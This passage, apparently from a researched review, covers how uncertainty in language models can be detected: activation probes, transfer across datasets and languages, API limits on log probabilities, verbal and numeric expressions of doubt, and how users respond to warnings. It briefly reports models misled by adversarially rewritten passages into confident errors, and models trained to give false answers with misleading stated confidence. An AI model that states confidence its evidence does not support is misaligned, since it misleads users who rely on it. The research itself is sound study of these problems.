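False information in the prompt can also produce confident errors. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, had another model rewrite the passages that came with factual questions so that they supported a wrong answer. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters often switched from mostly right to mostly wrong answers, while their measured uncertainty stayed low. Probes on the activations detected unreliable answers better than the uncertainty scores did. The probes may partly be detecting the conflict between the passage and what the model had learned, which would be absent when the model has learned a falsehood.

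### Do probes work on new questions?

A developer who uses a probe in a product can't choose the questions, so the probe has to work on data unlike its training set. When Orgad and colleagues tested probes for Mistral 7B on other datasets, most had an AUROC above 0.5 but rarely beat the best logit score, which needs no training. Transfer worked better between tasks that require similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about film roles. These figures are somewhat generous because the researchers counted an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6, though a user wouldn't know in advance that a probe's scores needed reversing.

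Kossen and colleagues found that probes for semantic entropy transfer better than probes for correctness. On datasets left out of training, the semantic entropy probes detected errors in short answers with an AUROC 7.7 to 10.5 points higher, depending on the model. A correctness probe may learn which topics are hard in its training set, which helps little on other datasets. Semantic entropy computed from sampled answers still detected errors better than either probe.

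Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) found in *CrossHallu* that detectors transfer partially between languages. They trained detectors on six models with up to 14 billion parameters, and used TruthfulQA in English, the same questions in Arabic, and HalluScore, a separate Arabic test. The table gives the average AUROC across the six models, calculated from the published results.

| Detector trained on | Tested on English TruthfulQA | Tested on Arabic TruthfulQA | Tested on HalluScore |
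|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

On average, the detectors lost more accuracy when the language changed than when the dataset changed within Arabic, but results varied widely between models. From English to Arabic TruthfulQA, the detector for Phi-4-mini stayed at 0.78 accuracy, while the one for Silma, an Arabic-focused model, fell to 0.43. Each test set had only about 200 questions, so small differences may be due to chance.

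These detectors combined activations with attention patterns and token probabilities, which allows a fairer test of activations than comparing them with an untrained logit score. When Alansari and colleagues trained the same classifier on each type of data separately, activations gave the strongest and most consistent results.

Activations can also help detect mistakes by agents that call other software. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) reports that a detector based on activations caught more faulty calls than two methods based on repeated sampling, but a larger share of its warnings were false alarms.

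### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information related to errors, but that information may have nothing to do with uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes did surprisingly well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even in early layers. Many of its questions have yes-or-no answers, which leave little room for differences in meaning, so a probe could predict low semantic entropy just by recognizing that type of question.

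Even if a probe finds real information about the truth, the model may not use it to choose tokens. On the Volvo question, for example, the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, but the model almost always wrote something else. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes, as Ferrando and colleagues did with refusals.

Those experiments also showed that a model can use information for one purpose and barely use it for another. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a certain player, film, city or song. Adding either feature shifted its answers only slightly, even though the unknown-name feature helps determine whether the model declines a factual question. The model leaned toward "yes" even for names about which it had got every fact wrong.

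## What can a user see of the model's uncertainty?

Someone using a chatbot usually sees only text, even when the model's probabilities or activations contain signs of uncertainty. Suppose a user asks for the birthdays of two scientists. The model gives 4 March a probability of 99% for the first scientist and 30% for the second, with the remaining 70% spread evenly over 70 other dates. Both replies can read "She was born on 4 March", because the sampler passes on only the chosen tokens.

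A user can recover some of the lost information by asking the question again, using a new conversation each time so that earlier answers don't become part of the input. At a temperature of 1, three further attempts all repeat an answer with a 30% probability only 3% of the time, compared with 97% of the time for an answer with a 99% probability. Agreement is less informative for probabilities in between, since all three attempts also repeat a 90% answer 73% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the second scientist's date rises from 30% to 93%, and three further attempts all repeat it 80% of the time.

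Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't expose a false date that has 99% of the probability, because nearly every answer will give that date. Kalai and colleagues' check withheld answers that changed between two attempts, but it still missed many wrong answers.

### Which services return probabilities?

Developers can sometimes see more than chatbot users, because they send requests through an application programming interface (API) with extra options. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main API, lists an option that returns the log probability of each token in a reply, along with those of up to 20 top candidates for that position. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer confirmed that a request for 20 candidates worked with the small model GPT-4.1 nano.

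Twenty candidates are enough to show kingstnap's flat distribution over birthdays. If the reply starts with the month, the developer would see 12 months at about 8% each and, after "July", 20 of the 31 days at about 3% each. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen month and day gives about 0.27%, or one in 365. The 20-candidate limit is a bigger problem for measures that need a longer list, such as Gabriel and Wang's first-token confidence, which uses the 100 most probable tokens.

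OpenAI's strongest models don't provide log probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them, along with any temperature and top-p settings, unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have the "none" option. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so developers who use them can get log probabilities only by turning reasoning off.

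*Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes an option in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers, that returns the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. The documentation of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, gives a range of 1 to 20 for the number of candidates. However, a developer reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer API leaves the option out.

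Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) mention no option for token probabilities among the changes from late September to early November.

### Which sampling settings can developers still change?

Developers are also losing control of the sampler. In July 2026, Google (2026) deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in its Gemini API. Deprecating a feature usually means that a company plans to remove it. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite already ignore custom values for these settings, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Schmalbach points out in a blog post on the change that a request can remain valid while the application loses controls its developer expected. A researcher who compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on these models would get no error message, but both sets of answers would come from the same setting.

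A request to Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, can return an error if it includes any of the three settings or supplies the start of the model's reply. Some researchers supply the start of the reply to get an option letter as the next token. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the three settings as removed from Claude Opus 4.7 in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them.

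Much of a reasoning model's uncertainty lies in the reasoning before its final answer, so the probabilities of the answer's tokens would reveal less than they seem to. A developer would also need to see how the reasoning varied, but Claude Haiku 5.5 leaves out the text of its reasoning unless the developer requests a summary.

Users can still sample repeatedly on all these services, but the extra replies cost money. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so a 2,000-token reply costs 8 cents and ten more to check it cost 80 cents. Researchers also can't correct for a temperature they can neither see nor set. In the birthday example, when the model gives an answer a 30% probability, three repeats all produce that answer either 3% or 80% of the time, depending on the temperature.

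Most research on output probabilities uses open-weight models because anyone can run them with any sampler and record the full distribution. Huang and colleagues' counts of confident errors, for example, come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. With the strongest closed models, outside researchers can measure accuracy and agreement, but often can't tell whether a false answer had a probability of 30% or 99%. Tuning may have made those models more or less overconfident than the open ones. OpenAI itself produced the best-known calibration result for a large closed model, GPT-4.

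### Do words of doubt mean what people think?

A model can also express doubt in its reply with words such as "probably" or "I think". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether such words predict errors. They collected 115 expressions from psychology studies in which people had rated how much certainty each one conveys. "Toss-up" had an average rating of 0.50, and "definite" had 0.99. They then gave models the list, asked them to use it when answering questions, and scored each answer by the average human rating of the expressions in it.

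These scores had an AUROC significantly above 0.5 in seven of eight tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. On science questions from SciQ, they were 5.6 points better than semantic entropy at detecting GPT-4o's errors. But on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, their AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to sound more certain than its right ones.

Duan and colleagues then replaced the human ratings with scores fitted to each model's record of right and wrong answers. The table compares some of the scores fitted to GPT-4o's answers on SciQ with the human ratings.

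| Expression | Fitted score for GPT-4o | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| Very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| Likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

The fitted scores look like rescaled ranks, but Duan and colleagues treat them as probabilities and conclude that GPT-4o's "very likely" conveys much less confidence than a person's. Every published score is a multiple of 1/31 (0.355 is 11/31, for example), which is what ranking the expressions and rescaling the ranks to run from 0 to 1 would produce. If they are ranks, the zero for "likely" means only that it ranked last, not that those answers were always wrong.

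The order of the expressions may not be reliable either. To get steadier scores for rare expressions, the method pulls the scores of similar expressions toward each other, and it measures similarity by shared three-unit sequences. If the units are characters, "likely" shares four of the six sequences in "unlikely" but only four of the nine in "very likely", so the method would treat "likely" as more similar to "unlikely" than to "very likely".

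Better evidence comes from how well the fitted scores predict errors on new questions. They raised GPT-4o's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.41 to about 0.6. In six other tests of three models, their AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, and in five of the six it was higher than the AUROC of two scores based on token probabilities. So the words carry some information, but people who read them in the ordinary way will sometimes be misled. The tests compare the words with correctness, not with the probabilities, so they don't show whether a model writes "likely" when its distribution is flatter. The prompt also asked for such words, which ordinary users rarely do.

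### Where the words come from

A model that only predicts text learns how often people write "I don't know" after similar questions, so it has no particular reason to write those words when it lacks a fact itself. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* by training a 318-million-parameter model only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early 20th century.

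They first measured the model's perplexity on 92 descriptions of real historical events, 92 of invented events, and 92 in which a real person did something invented. Perplexity is higher when the model finds a text more improbable. A perplexity of 31 means the model was as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens. Perplexity averaged 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones, so the probabilities reflected some knowledge of history.

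However, the model expressed doubt in words more often on familiar kinds of question (a rate of 8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). Chen and colleagues explain this by a convention in the training text, where officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. They call the difference suggestive because it comes from seven successive copies of one model during training, which are not independent.

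The same study tested four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese models. The English models expressed doubt about 4% of the time on both kinds of question, and the Japanese models almost never did. When asked to complete a sentence about the population of Mars, the largest GPT-2 model wrote "6.6 billion people". None of the eight models expressed significantly more doubt on unfamiliar questions.

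This fits the assumption in Kalai and colleagues' theory that a calibrated base model declines as often as its training texts do, whether or not it has learned the fact. But the evidence is limited to models with at most 1.6 billion parameters, and the tests used only 30 questions in English and 10 in Japanese. These models are too small to support Chen and colleagues' broader conclusion that language modeling alone never produces honest expressions of doubt. Their claim that tuning can link expressions of doubt to what the model has learned is better supported, since tuning did this in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

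### Confidence stated as a number

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, the sampler draws that percentage as text, just as it draws the word "likely", though the percentage seems more precise. A model can give a birthday a probability of 30% and then write that it is 95% sure, because nothing forces the two numbers to match.

In Gabriel and Wang's tests, models' stated confidence identified errors better than chance but less well than first-token confidence. A chatbot user who asks "How sure are you?" therefore gets some useful information, but less than a developer who can read the probabilities. Stated confidence can also be badly wrong, as Asad and colleagues found with models trained to give false answers.

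Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. Chen and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers. Its stated confidence was well calibrated, and remained moderately calibrated on questions unlike those in its training.

A developer can also use questions with known answers to convert a model's words into percentages. When Duan and colleagues did this for GPT-4o on two math datasets and one medical dataset, the average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.131 to 0.028. The conversion brings the percentages closer to the model's actual accuracy, but it does little to help separate right answers from wrong ones.

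### What people do with a warning

Showing doubt helps only if people act on it, and the wording seems to matter. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) with 404 participants. When the system's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and did better on the task. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The impersonal wording may still help, since a real but smaller effect could give the same result.

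The benefit also depends on which answers get a warning. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and users reject the 20 that come with a warning. If 15 of the warnings are on wrong answers, users accept 75 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so their error rate falls from 20% to about 6%. If the warnings are random, users accept about 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Their error rate is still about 20%, and they have rejected about 16 right answers.

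Showing users high confidence can do harm in the same way. If the confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted were labeled "95% sure", users would be more likely to believe them.

People may also become less willing to admit that they don't know something when an AI system offers an answer. In five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants, Marcoccia and colleagues (2026) gave people deliberately wrong AI advice. In one experiment, the share of questions that participants declined to answer fell from 44% to 3%. Among participants who were not paid for accuracy, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 while accuracy fell.

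Because the advice was always wrong, we can't use the loss of accuracy to predict how a mostly reliable chatbot would affect accuracy. The rise in confidence is more worrying for ordinary use, since someone who no longer doubts an answer has little reason to ask again.
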